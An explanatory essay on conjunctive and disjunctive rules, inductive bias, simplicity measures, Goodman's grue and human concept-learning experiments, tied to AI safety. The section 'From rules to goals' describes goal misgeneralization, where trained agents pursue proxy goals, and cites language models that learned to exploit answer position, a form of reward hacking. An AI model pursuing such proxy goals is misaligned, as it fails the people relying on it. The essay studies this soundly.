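# Conjunctive and disjunctive rules in learning, and the goals models acquire from ambiguous training

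## Rules, features and training data that fit more than one rule

A conjunctive rule requires every one of several features, while a disjunctive rule requires only one of them. If the features always occur together, the two rules give the same answers, so the examples don't determine which one a learner will adopt. The learner may come to require both features, accept either, follow one and ignore the other, or add them up. Psychologists have found that people in this position often lean towards the conjunction, and computer scientists have studied related questions about artificial neural networks. This matters for AI safety because a system trained by reward can acquire a goal that its developers did not intend when that goal fits the training as well as the intended one.

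### Features and rules

A feature is a property that an input either has or lacks. Suppose the inputs are objects on a screen, feature A is being yellow, and feature B is being a line. A rule, also called a Boolean function, takes an object's features and returns yes or no. Two features allow four kinds of object, so four answers define a rule completely. A truth table lists these answers, with one row for each combination of features. Since each of the four rows has two possible answers, there are 2⁴ = 16 different rules on two features. The extension of a rule is the set of all possible inputs for which it returns yes. Two rules with the same extension have the same truth table, even if they are worded differently.

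The conjunctive rule A AND B returns yes only when both features are present, so it returns yes only for yellow lines. The disjunctive rule A OR B returns yes when at least one is present, so it also returns yes for yellow gems and red lines. This "or" is inclusive, whereas exclusive or returns no when both features are present. A single-feature rule depends on only one feature.

An additive rule gives each feature a weight, sums the weights of the features that are present, and returns yes if the sum is above a threshold. Computer scientists call such rules linear threshold functions. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) describes them as a fundamental type of Boolean function and allows the weights and threshold to be any real numbers. On two features, the additive rules overlap with the rules above. If A and B each have a weight of 1, a threshold of 1.5 gives A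 AND B, and a threshold of 0.5 gives A OR B. If B's weight is 0 and the threshold is 0.5, the result is the single-feature rule A. A truth table with two features therefore may not show that a learner is using an additive rule. The difference shows up when the learner's response is graded, because two features then produce a stronger yes than one, or when there are more features. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) treats the majority rule as a sum score with a threshold at half the number of items. On three features, this rule returns yes when at least two are present, so it is neither the conjunction of all three nor their disjunction.

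### The smallest ambiguous case

Suppose a teacher shows a learner only yellow lines, labelled yes, and red gems, labelled no. These examples determine two rows of the truth table. The other two rows, for yellow gems and red lines, could each be yes or no, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the 16 rules fit all the examples.

| Object | A (yellow) | B (line) | Answer in training | A AND B | A | B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
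| Yellow line | present | present | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Yellow gem | present | absent | none | no | yes | no | yes |
| Red line | absent | present | none | no | no | yes | yes |
| Red gem | absent | absent | no | no | no | no | no |

This is an ambiguous training set, meaning one that two or more different rules fit perfectly. The four rules give different answers only on objects with exactly one of the features. A separating example is an input on which rules that fit the training set equally well give different answers. Here there are two, the yellow gem and the red line, and both are needed to identify the rule. If a learner answers yes to the yellow gem, it may have learned either A alone or A OR B, and its answer to the red line shows which. More yellow lines would not help, because all four rules give the same answer on them.

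Of the four rules, the conjunction covers the fewest cases and the disjunction the most, with the single-feature rules in between. Choosing among them therefore partly means deciding how broadly to apply a positive label to new cases.

The ambiguity grows very quickly with the number of features. If n features always occur together, training still settles only two of the 2ⁿ rows, so 2 to the power (2ⁿ − 2) rules fit. That makes 64 rules for three features and 16,384 for four. The 64 include the majority rule and less natural rules such as the parity rule, which returns yes whenever the number of features present is odd.

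### What fills in the open rows

The examples don't determine the answers in the two open rows, so those answers depend on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it choose one rule over another that fits the data equally well. Gordon and DesJardins cite the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as anything, apart from agreement with the examples, that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another. Any learner that answers on new inputs needs a bias of this kind. Even a program that only memorises its examples has one, because it needs a default answer for everything else. On the table above, it computes A AND B if the default is no, and A OR B if the default is yes.

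The same thing happens with quantities. AISafety.info imagines someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The lines are a decent approximation between the points, but far outside them they rise or fall forever, which no one's energy level does. More data would not fix this, because the problem is the method of drawing the lines.

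In a neural network the bias is harder to see. The simplest building block is the perceptron, which LibreTexts' *Perceptrons* introduces as a device for weighing evidence, such as reasons for and against going to a cheese festival. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A single perceptron therefore computes an additive rule, and it cannot compute every rule. For exclusive or, it would have to output 1 for an object with exactly one of two features, so each weight would have to exceed the threshold. It would also have to output 0 for an object with neither feature, so the threshold would have to be at least 0. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 for an object with both features. A network with layers can compute exclusive or because its units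 can take the outputs of earlier units as inputs. One unit computes A OR B, another computes A AND B, and a final unit combines them by giving the first a positive weight and the second a negative one.

The standard algorithm for setting a large network's weights is stochastic gradient descent, as the textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning explains. Training usually starts from random weights. The algorithm takes a few examples, measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would shrink or enlarge that error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that shrinks it. This requires units whose output changes smoothly, unlike the perceptron's, which jumps from 0 to 1. The algorithm repeats the process with more examples many thousands of times. On the training set above, it computes errors only for yellow lines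 and red gems, never for a yellow gem. The network will still give some answer for a yellow gem, because the weights that training adjusted on yellow lines also apply to yellow gems.

A network takes numbers as inputs, so an absent feature also needs a numerical value. Absence is 0 in 0/1 coding and −1 in ±1 coding, while presence is 1 in both. If each feature has a weight of 1, an object with both features, one or neither has a sum of 2, 1 or 0 in 0/1 coding, and of 2, 0 or −2 in ±1 coding. With a suitable threshold, a unit can represent either A AND B or A OR B in both codings, but the effect of a given threshold depends on the coding. A threshold of 0 gives A OR B in 0/1 coding, whereas in ±1 coding it leaves objects with one feature exactly at the threshold.

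### From rules to goals

In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) learns from rewards for what it does. A proxy goal earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent learns a proxy goal from a correct training signal and competently pursues it in new situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, usually finds it in the top-left corner, and learns to go to the corner. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that got stuck when they flipped its view upside down. They do not count this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent was no longer pursuing anything. When developers give a system a goal that is itself an imperfect stand-in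 for what they want, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification instead.

A goal is like a rule that divides outcomes into those worth reaching and the rest, so training can be ambiguous between goals too. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviours are optimal for both under all the conditions available in training. They prove that if a training method can produce any agent that is optimal in such an environment, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside it. In a language-model example from *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was at position A, and the models learned to pick that position.

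Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a counterpart to the separating example, a "distinguishing" level, in which an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the true goal. A few such levels may not be enough, because an agent that always pursues the proxy can still count as well trained if their share of training is no larger than the shortfall from perfect performance that the training method tolerates. Like the theorem of Friedl and colleagues, this result shows that a bad outcome is possible. It doesn't show how likely that outcome is, because it doesn't account for inductive bias.

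Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot in a maze, then tested it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. In the 102 runs where the red line didn't block the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. This is evidence against the single-feature rule "line" and is what we would expect from the rule "yellow". The conjunction and the disjunction are harder to rule out. An agent with the goal "yellow OR line" would count either object as a success and might use colour to choose between them. An agent with the goal "yellow AND line" would count neither as a success and might head for the closest match. The choice between the two objects shows which feature has more weight, but finding out which objects satisfy the goal would require offering the gem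 alone and the red line alone, and seeing whether the agent goes to each.

If learners fill in the missing rows in a regular way, developers might be able to foresee which goal a model will acquire. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on inductive biases. Shah and colleagues concede that their account predicts only that either goal could result. They expect inductive bias to make one much more likely in practice, and they hope that understanding it better could make prediction possible. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* offers a guess that agents tend to learn the simpler goal because it constrains fewer of the network's parameters. A preference for rules that are simple by some stated measure is called a simplicity bias, and the guess is vague unless that measure is specified.

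Which function training finds may be hard to predict. Shah and colleagues note that it also depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, so any regularity may hold only on average over many training runs. Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that the choice among them was often inexplicable. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports that matching a training method to a dataset still relies largely on trial and error, and that principled approaches are limited to toy settings such as Boolean functions.

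The evidence from controlled settings is more encouraging. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some of them on two different objects in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects that it had not encountered together. Nothing in the training determined how the agents should choose. Even so, for the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. A model that values an object as a weighted sum of its features, which is the additive rule in graded form, also predicted much of the behaviour from the training history alone. Shape usually counted for more than colour in these agents. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse with the yellow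 gem, although both groups trained networks on images of mazes with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so a forecast such as "networks prefer colour" is evidently too coarse.

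## Whether a conjunction is simpler than a disjunction

Even if learners prefer simple rules, we would need to know whether "yellow and a line" is simpler than "yellow or a line" to predict what an agent trained on yellow lines will do with a yellow gem. The usual measures of simplicity give these two rules the same score, but differ on whether following a single feature is simpler than either. A preference for AND over OR must therefore come from something else, such as how engineers code the features or a difference in how much a yes and a no matter.

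### De Morgan's law

The tie follows from De Morgan's law, NOT (A AND B) = (NOT A) OR (NOT B). For example, an object is not a yellow line exactly when it is not yellow or not a line. If we replace A with NOT A and B with NOT B, the double negations on the right cancel, giving NOT ((NOT A) AND (NOT B)) = A OR B. So negating every input and the output turns AND into OR. The same operation turns OR into AND and leaves the single-feature rule A unchanged.

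A box with two locks opens if the first key and the second key are both present, and stays shut if the first or the second is missing. The same mechanism can therefore be described by a conjunctive rule for when it opens or a disjunctive rule for when it stays shut.

Negating both inputs and the output turns AND into OR, so any measure that gives a rule the same score after these negations must rate the two equally. Most measures of simplicity do this, because they depend on how the output varies with the inputs, not on which value means "present" or "yes".

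### Scores for the three rules

| Measure | A AND B | A OR B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula length (symbols) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of inputs accepted | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1 |
| Polynomial degree | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Formula length is the number of symbols in the shortest formula for the rule, not counting brackets. "A AND B" and "A OR B" each have three symbols, two for the features and one for the connective. Singh (2019), in *Context, Content, and the Occasional Costs of Implicature Computation*, counts only literals, which are occurrences of a feature or its negation. AND and OR then score 2 each, and exclusive or scores 4. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, count binary connectives instead, so AND and OR score 1 each. AND and OR tie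 in symbols only if the language has a word for each. In a language with just AND and NOT, the shortest way to write A OR B is NOT ((NOT A) AND (NOT B)), which has six symbols. In a language with just OR and NOT, the conjunction has six symbols and the disjunction has three. The other two counts ignore NOT, so they give a tie in all three languages.

The share of inputs a rule accepts is the number of truth-table rows with the answer yes, divided by the total number of rows. AND and OR differ only on this line of the comparison table, and they are equal on the next line, entropy. Mingard and colleagues define the entropy of a rule that accepts a share p of the inputs as −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). It measures how hard the answer is to guess for someone who knows the rule but hasn't seen the object. For AND, p is 1/4, so the entropy is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.5 + 0.311 = 0.811 bits.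 For OR, p is 3/4, which gives the same two terms in the opposite order.

Polynomial degree requires turning the rule into algebra. In ±1 coding, with yes as +1 and no as −1, there is exactly one way to write each rule as a polynomial in which no variable is squared:

AND = (−1 + a + b + ab)/2

OR = (1 + a + b − ab)/2

For a yellow gem, a is 1 and b is −1, so the AND formula gives (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/2 = −1, which means no, and the OR formula gives (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/2 = 1, which means yes. The two formulas differ only in the signs of the constant and of ab. A formula's degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. Both formulas have degree two because they contain ab, while the single-feature rule is just a and has degree one.

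*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) describes average sensitivity as a common measure of simplicity for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The influence of a feature is the probability that flipping it changes the answer for a randomly chosen object, and average sensitivity is the sum of the influences. Under AND, changing an object's colour matters only if the object is a line, so colour has an influence of 1/2. Shape also has an influence of 1/2, so the sum is 1. Under OR, colour matters only if the object is not a line, so both influences are again 1/2 and the sum is again 1. Under the rule "yellow", colour has an influence of 1 and shape has none, so the sum is also 1. A feature's influence also equals the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain it, and squaring removes the signs that distinguish AND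 from OR.

Haris and colleagues argue that average sensitivity doesn't extend naturally to real-valued inputs, and propose measuring noise stability instead, which is how little the output changes when random noise is applied to all the inputs at once. Noise stability doesn't break the tie between AND and OR either. If noise flips each of two features with a probability of 1/4, the output stays the same 78% of the time for both AND and OR, compared with 75% for the single-feature rule.

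So the measures agree about AND and OR but disagree about the single feature. It is simpler than either by length and degree, less simple by entropy and noise stability, and equally simple by average sensitivity. The tie on average sensitivity holds only for two features. With ten features, the conjunction and the disjunction of all ten each have an average sensitivity of 0.02 and an entropy of 0.011 bits, while the single-feature rule still scores 1 on both. Yet the conjunction takes 19 symbols to write, compared with one for the single feature. Someone who expects networks to learn "the simplest rule" from ten features that always occur together could therefore predict reliance on one feature or on all ten, depending on the measure.

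A bound from Mingard and colleagues partly explains this. The number of connectives in the shortest formula is less than 2n times the number of yes rows or the number of no rows, whichever is smaller. A rule with very low entropy therefore can't have an extremely long formula, but the single feature has a very short formula and the highest possible entropy. The difference matters because Mingard and colleagues also prove that certain networks with random weights are biased towards low entropy.

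Haris and colleagues also looked at how many inputs affect the output of real language models. In GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa, every one of the 256 tokens (pieces of text) in a sequence had some influence, but a few had a disproportionate influence, usually including the first and last. This looks like a preference for few features, though the models weren't strictly following a single-feature rule. Counting relevant inputs doesn't show whether AND or OR is simpler, because both depend on two.

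### What can break the tie

One tie-breaker is the choice of which value marks a feature as present. If 1 marks presence and 0 marks absence, the product ab is 1 only when both features are present, so AND = ab and OR = a + b − ab. The conjunction has one term and the disjunction has three. If 1 marks absence instead, the disjunction becomes 1 − ab, with two terms, and the conjunction becomes 1 − a − b + ab, with four. Which rule has fewer terms therefore depends on the coding. In ±1 coding, both rules have four terms.

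Treating yes differently from no also breaks the tie between conjunction and disjunction. Singh uses this to address an old psychological finding that people learn conjunctive concepts more easily than disjunctive ones. He points out that complexity can't explain it, since both take two literals. The same problem arises with "all" and "some", which are like AND and OR applied to a whole group. The smallest machine that can check whether all the items on a list have a feature needs two internal states, the same number as for "some". Yet people whose evidence fits both tend to conclude that the rule is "all".

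Singh answers that you learn more about an object from being told that a conjunction is true of it than from being told that a disjunction is. If someone says that an object is yellow and a line, only one of the four kinds of object is left, so the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits. If they say that it is yellow or a line, three kinds are left, and if these are equally likely, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. For a disjunction of k features, it is log₂ (2ᵏ − 1). Singh adds the remaining uncertainty to the number of literals, which gives scores of 2 for AND, 3.58 for OR and 5 for exclusive or. This matches the order of difficulty that people have with them. Counting the remaining kinds instead would not have worked, because inclusive disjunctions of five or more features would score higher than exclusive ones.

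Singh developed this account to explain how people process ambiguous sentences, such as "Maria ate cake or ice cream", and offers it only as a possible rationale for concept learning. It also depends on considering only the yes answers. A no from a conjunction leaves three kinds of object, while a no from a disjunction leaves one. Averaged over all four kinds, the remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits for both rules, so they tie again. The account could still be right about people, who may well care more about what a concept includes than about what it leaves out. It's less clear why a yes should count for more in a network that receives equal numbers of yes and no examples.

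The size of the extension can matter too, depending on how the teacher chooses examples. Suppose the teacher picks objects at random from those the rule accepts, and the learner sees three yellow lines. This is certain under AND, but under OR each pick has a one in three chance of being a yellow line, so the probability of three in a row is 1/27. The examples therefore favour AND by 27 to 1. But if the teacher picks objects at random from all four kinds and then labels them, three yellow lines are equally likely under both rules and favour neither.

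### Grue and the choice of features

So far the features have been yellow and line, but a learner might use different ones. The English word "vixen" stands for a conjunction (female and fox), and "sibling" stands for a disjunction (brother or sister). A learner who has these words can treat each combination as a single feature.

Suppose a learner has one feature for each of the four kinds of object: yellow line, yellow gem, red line and red gem. The rule A AND B is then the single feature "yellow line", and A OR B is the absence of the single feature "red gem". The rule A, which used to be the simplest, becomes the disjunction "yellow line or yellow gem". Each rule still picks out the same objects, but formula length now ranks the rules in the opposite order.

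The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous with the invented colour word "grue". An object is grue if someone observes it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Before t, every green emerald that anyone has seen is also grue, so the evidence is an ambiguous training set. The separating examples are emeralds that nobody observes before t, which are green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue.

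Goodman answered the objection that grue's definition contains an "or" by defining a second word, bleen, with green and blue swapped. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t", so in their vocabulary green is the disjunctive term. Goodman (1984) concludes that a valid inductive inference requires the right categories as well as the right formal relations between sentences.

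One difference between grue and our case is that replacing green and blue with grue and bleen loses no information and adds no features. With two features, this sort of replacement only rearranges the four kinds of object, so it can't change how many of them a rule accepts. Each new feature must still cover exactly two of the four. A single-feature rule can therefore become something like "both or neither", which also accepts two kinds. A conjunction accepts only one kind, so it can become a single feature only in a vocabulary with extra features, like the one with a feature for every kind of object.

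In a layered neural network, the outputs of earlier units become extra features for later units. If an earlier unit is active only for yellow lines, a later unit that copies it follows a single input feature, although the network as a whole computes a conjunction of yellow and line. A claim that a network has learned a conjunctive rule is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the features.

Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that Goodman's argument requires a perfect symmetry between the two vocabularies, so that any evidence for green is equally evidence for grue, and argues that this requirement defeats it. In practice the symmetry is rarely perfect, because other facts about the world distinguish green from grue. The forum post *The New Riddle of Induction* also replies to Goodman, proposing that there is a neutral perspective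 on colour and that reasoners can be fairly confident, though never certain, that theirs is the neutral one.

### Natural properties

A more ambitious reply is that some properties are more natural than others, in the philosopher David Lewis's term, whatever language anyone speaks. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains, Lewis thought that some properties are perfectly natural, that physics has a central role in finding them, and that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of them. On this view, green is more natural than grue, and the perfectly natural properties provide a fixed vocabulary for measuring the length of a formula.

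This helps the single feature but doesn't obviously help either AND or OR. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, Lewis would count being negatively charged as much more natural than being negatively charged or part of a spoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a matching example with "and", in which being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. So adding a condition makes a property less natural with either connective. We also can't decide by looking for an "or" in the definition, because any property F is equivalent both to "(F or G) and (F or not G)" and to "(F and G) or (F and not G)". Some philosophers have asked whether "and" is more natural than "or". Ted Sider holds that at least one of the two belongs to the fundamental structure of reality, but that doesn't settle which one.

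Lewis also thought that sharing natural properties makes things similar. Here too, conjunctions seem to have an advantage only if we consider just the objects that satisfy the rule. Any two yellow lines share both features, while a yellow gem and a red line both satisfy "yellow or a line" but share neither. However, the yellow gem and the red line also both fail the conjunction, whereas only red gems fail the disjunction.

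Similarity is an unreliable guide to natural classes. Rudolf Carnap tried to define them as the largest classes in which any two members are similar. Goodman objected that if A, B and C are three such classes, the definition also puts everything that belongs to at least two of them into one class. Any two of these things are together in A, B or C, but there may be no one of the three that contains them all. Membership in this new class follows the majority rule on three features, so a learner that groups objects by similarity might end up with an additive rule.

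Using naturalness to predict what a learner will do raises a further difficulty. In the nineteenth century the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that the word "jade" applies to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so in a mineralogist's vocabulary jade is a disjunction. Before Damour, nobody had any reason to generalise more cautiously about jade than about turquoise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there would have been something irrational about doing so. One response is that naturalness should be assessed for the thinker's concepts rather than for the properties behind them. This seems right for predicting generalisation, since a learner can only use the distinctions it has.

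In a different objection, Shamik Dasgupta invents a rival ranking, "graturalness", which places grue above green, and asks why we should care about naturalness instead. If someone answers that natural properties make things similar, he invents a matching notion of "grimilarity". This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that beliefs about natural properties are more valuable for their own sake. It is less serious for predicting how learners generalise, where it would be enough to show that they do in fact favour natural properties. There may be no single ranking to test, however, because sceptics doubt that the same properties have short definitions, make things similar and are easy to refer to.

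### Fixed inputs

For an artificial network, a more practical reply is that its engineers have already chosen a vocabulary. If a network receives two numbers, one for yellow and one for line, then A AND B is a definite function of those numbers. Recoding the inputs creates a different training problem, and the experimenter can train on both. If the network prefers AND when 1 means present and OR when 1 means absent, with the same labels on the same objects, the preference comes from the coding. If it prefers AND either way, the preference must come from something else, perhaps how training treats the two labels.

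This works well for small experiments in which the features are the inputs, but less well for images, where the inputs are the brightness values of pixels. Screens usually mix colours from red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow object can differ from a red one only in the green value of each pixel. Whether an object is a line depends on many pixels at once. A formula written in pixel values would therefore be much shorter for colour than for shape, and a bias towards short formulas would predict that agents follow colour. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' maze did, but shape usually counted for more in Brown and Young's experiments, so the prediction can be wrong even when fixing the input coding has made "simple" precise.

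## How people sort objects when two rules fit

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared how people learn conjunctive and disjunctive rules. In a typical experiment, participants sort objects by whether they belong to a category and learn from the experimenter's corrections. Lyle Bourne found that people learn conjunctions faster than disjunctions. Adults who search efficiently for a conjunction often try the same strategies on a disjunction, where those strategies don't work. In 1956 Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin attributed this to a preference for testing a guess on objects that should belong to the category if the guess is right.

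In 2000 Jacob Feldman tested 41 types of rule and found that people have more difficulty with a rule when its shortest formula is longer. But formula length can't explain why OR is harder than AND, because their shortest formulas are equally long.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) found the same advantage for AND in a much larger experiment, reported in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*. They asked 1,596 people to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. The word had one of 108 meanings. Each participant saw up to 25 small sets of objects in three shapes, three colours and three sizes, judged which objects were wudsy, and then saw the correct answers. People were more accurate when the word meant "circle and blue" than when it meant "circle or blue".

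However, accuracy is a poor guide to preference here. Only one in nine of the possible objects is a blue circle, while five in nine are circles, blue, or both. Someone who had learned only these rates, and guessed yes that often, would be right about 80% of the time for the conjunction and 51% for the disjunction. Piantadosi and colleagues add that a learner with no preference might still find "circle and blue" easier to learn, because its positive examples are rarer and may be more informative.

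### One set of examples, two rules

Abriola, Tano and colleagues (2021), in *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases*, avoided this problem by using a set of examples that fits both a conjunction and a disjunction. They recruited 100 people online and showed them boxes, each containing six symbols. Each symbol came from a different pair, such as a plus sign or a cross, so there were 2⁶ = 64 possible boxes. The symbols appeared in random positions, and each pair's role varied between participants.

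In the first of six rounds, a participant might see examples that fit both "contains a circle or a plus sign" and "contains an upward arrow and a question mark". These rules divide the 64 boxes as follows.

| Circle or plus sign? | Both arrow and question mark? | Boxes | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 12 | in the category |
| no | no | 12 | not in the category |
| yes | no | 36 | not shown |
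| no | yes | 4 | not shown |

Participants studied the 24 labelled boxes, then saw them again without labels and had to pick out the members of the category. They repeated this until they made no mistakes. Finally, they chose from a set of new boxes, all of which were separating examples from the last two rows of the table. Someone who had learned the disjunction would choose those with a circle or a plus sign, and someone who had learned the conjunction would choose those with both an arrow and a question mark.

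Abriola and colleagues prove that any rule that fits the examples must use both features of the disjunction or both features of the conjunction, though it may use others as well. A participant therefore could not have succeeded with a simpler mixture, such as a rule about only circles and arrows.

Of the 100 participants, 77 made choices that matched the conjunction, 11 made choices that matched the disjunction, and 12 made choices that matched neither. If people had chosen between the two rules at random, the probability of a result this lopsided would have been less than one in a trillion.

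Nine participants, however, gave explanations that focused on the boxes outside the category. Someone who thinks "a box is out if it lacks the arrow or lacks the question mark" has a disjunction in mind but sorts the boxes as someone using the conjunction would. Even if all nine were among the 77, moving them to the other group leaves 68 for the conjunction and 20 for the disjunction, a split that is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

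The two rules are about different symbols, so the first round measures whether people prefer AND or OR. It doesn't measure what people do with two features that always occur together, though the last round comes closer to measuring this.

### Later rounds

In the second round, the features that had fitted a disjunction fitted a conjunction, and vice versa. Of the 77 people who had used a conjunction, 64 used one again, which meant switching to different features. Seven kept their features and used a disjunction, and six made choices that fitted neither rule. Of the 11 who had used a disjunction, ten kept their features and switched to a conjunction. People may have used conjunctions so often out of a habit formed in the first round or because they preferred them from the start, and Abriola and colleagues conclude that their design can't separate the two explanations.

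Rounds three to five compared a rule of three symbols with one of 15, counting features and connectives but not negations. The short rule was a conjunction of two features. The long rule used three other features. If the first was present, the second and third had to be both present or both absent. If the first was absent, at least one of the other two had to be present. Of the 300 responses, 280 fitted the short rule, two fitted the long one and 18 fitted neither. Since the short rule was always a conjunction, these rounds don't isolate the effect of length. But the ratio was 140 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 in the first round, where the rules were equally long, so length probably mattered a great deal.

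The sixth round tested whether people reuse features. In the fifth round, almost everyone would have relied on the same two features. In the sixth, participants could sort the examples by a conjunction of those two features or by a conjunction of two others. The four positive examples satisfied both conjunctions, and the 36 negative examples satisfied neither. Participants could also sort them by requiring three of the four features, or all four.

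Abriola and colleagues used the boxes each person chose to infer which features that person was using. They scored a person 1 for using only the two recent features, 0 for using only the other two, and in between for using a mixture, with 0.5 for using all four. People who picked a combination at random would average 0.5. The 89 participants in the analysis averaged 0.68, so they tended to reuse the recent features even though both conjunctions had the same form and length.

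Earlier experience strengthened this tendency. The design had already led one group to use the same two features in rounds three and four, and that group averaged 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the other. It's less clear whether reusing features also made people faster. The group that could reuse features in round four was significantly faster only when five people with extreme times were excluded.

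The sixth round has the same structure as the yellow lines and red gems. Here A means "has both recent features" and B means "has both of the other features". Every positive example has A and B, and every negative example has neither, so the same four rules fit. Most participants followed A alone, and several required all four features, which is the rule A AND B.

Apparently nobody adopted A OR B. All seven boxes in the test fitted that rule, while no more than four fitted any of the others. All but five participants chose exactly the boxes that fitted some conjunction of the features, and those five were one box away from doing so. A AND B and A OR B both take seven symbols to write, so rule length doesn't explain the result. Practice may partly explain it, because every participant had already spent five rounds on examples that fitted a two-feature conjunction.

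### The size principle

One possible explanation is how people think the examples were chosen. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths (2001) analysed generalisation using the "size principle". By this principle, three yellow lines favoured AND over OR by 27 to 1 when the teacher picked them at random from the objects that fit the rule.

In the first round of the experiment, the conjunction accepts 16 boxes and the disjunction accepts 48. A positive example therefore has a probability of 1/16 under the conjunction and 1/48 under the disjunction, so it favours the conjunction by 3 to 1. If the draws are independent, twelve such examples favour it by 3¹² to 1, or about 531,000 to 1.

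But there were also 12 negative examples. The conjunction excludes 48 boxes and the disjunction excludes 16. If the teacher picks negative examples at random from the boxes the rule excludes, each one favours the disjunction by 3 to 1, and together they exactly cancel the evidence from the positive examples.

The same tie arises without the size principle. By De Morgan's law, swapping the labels and replacing every symbol with the other one in its pair turns each kind of rule into the other, while the examples keep the same structure. A learner who treats the two labels alike, and the two symbols in each pair alike, would therefore have no reason to prefer either rule. The symbols probably did not cause the preference, since a cross is not obviously the absence of a plus sign. People must therefore have treated yes and no differently.

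If people choose rules in proportion to the odds, a small difference in weight between positive and negative examples could explain the 7 to 1 ratio. That ratio corresponds to the evidence from fewer than two positive examples, so giving each negative example about 15% less weight than each positive one would be enough. If people ignored the negative examples altogether, we would expect almost nobody to choose the disjunction, but 11 people did.

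Other evidence counts against the size principle as an account of how people learn rules. In the experiments in *Learning multiple rules simultaneously*, participants learned two rules about strings of syllables, a repetition pattern and a restriction on the first or last syllable. Equal numbers of strings fitted each rule, so the size principle does not predict that either would be easier to learn, but participants learned the restriction better.

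They also rejected strings that broke one rule more often than strings that broke neither, and less often than strings that broke both. People applying a strict conjunction would reject all strings with a violation equally often, and people applying a disjunction would accept any string that followed at least one rule. An additive rule would produce the intermediate rates, but so would a mixture of people who each followed a different rule. A mixture is plausible because Piantadosi and colleagues found that individuals often seemed to grasp a rule suddenly and then answer almost perfectly, while average accuracy across participants rose gradually.

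### Attention to positive examples

A simpler explanation is that people look for what the members of a category have in common, so the rule they find depends on whether they compare the positive or the negative examples. In the first round, every positive example contains an arrow and a question mark, but neither the circle nor the plus sign appears in all of them, so comparing the positive examples leads to the conjunction. The negative examples all lack both the circle and the plus sign, so comparing those leads to the disjunction.

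*Similarity-Dissimilarity Competition in Disjunctive Classification Tasks* (Mathy, Haladjian and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bruner and colleagues as evidence that people rely mostly on positive information and avoid cues about what an object is not. Models that Piantadosi and colleagues fitted to their data also indicated that people remember positive examples better than negative ones.

Better memory for positive examples would not by itself favour the conjunction. Both rules fit every example in the first round, so forgetting some negative ones doesn't make either rule fit better. Memory would matter if people look for features shared by the examples they remember, or apply the size principle mainly to those examples.

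The experiment by Abriola and colleagues also encouraged people to concentrate on the positive examples. Participants saw all of these before any negative ones, and had to click on them during training. The experimenters did this so that they could assume people were forming a rule for membership rather than exclusion. This makes the choices easier to interpret, but the figure of 77 may partly reflect the presentation. A direct test would be to show the negative examples first and ask people to click on those. If attention explains the preference, many more participants should then choose the disjunction.

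The "wudsy" experiment allows a rough version of this test because some of its rules come in pairs that divide the objects in the same way but swap the labels. Guessing at the right rate works equally well for both rules in a pair, so the problem with comparing AND and OR doesn't arise. When all 108 rules are ranked by accuracy, "circle and blue" comes 15th and "not both circle and blue" comes 28th. "Circle or blue" comes 32nd and "neither circle nor blue" comes 48th.

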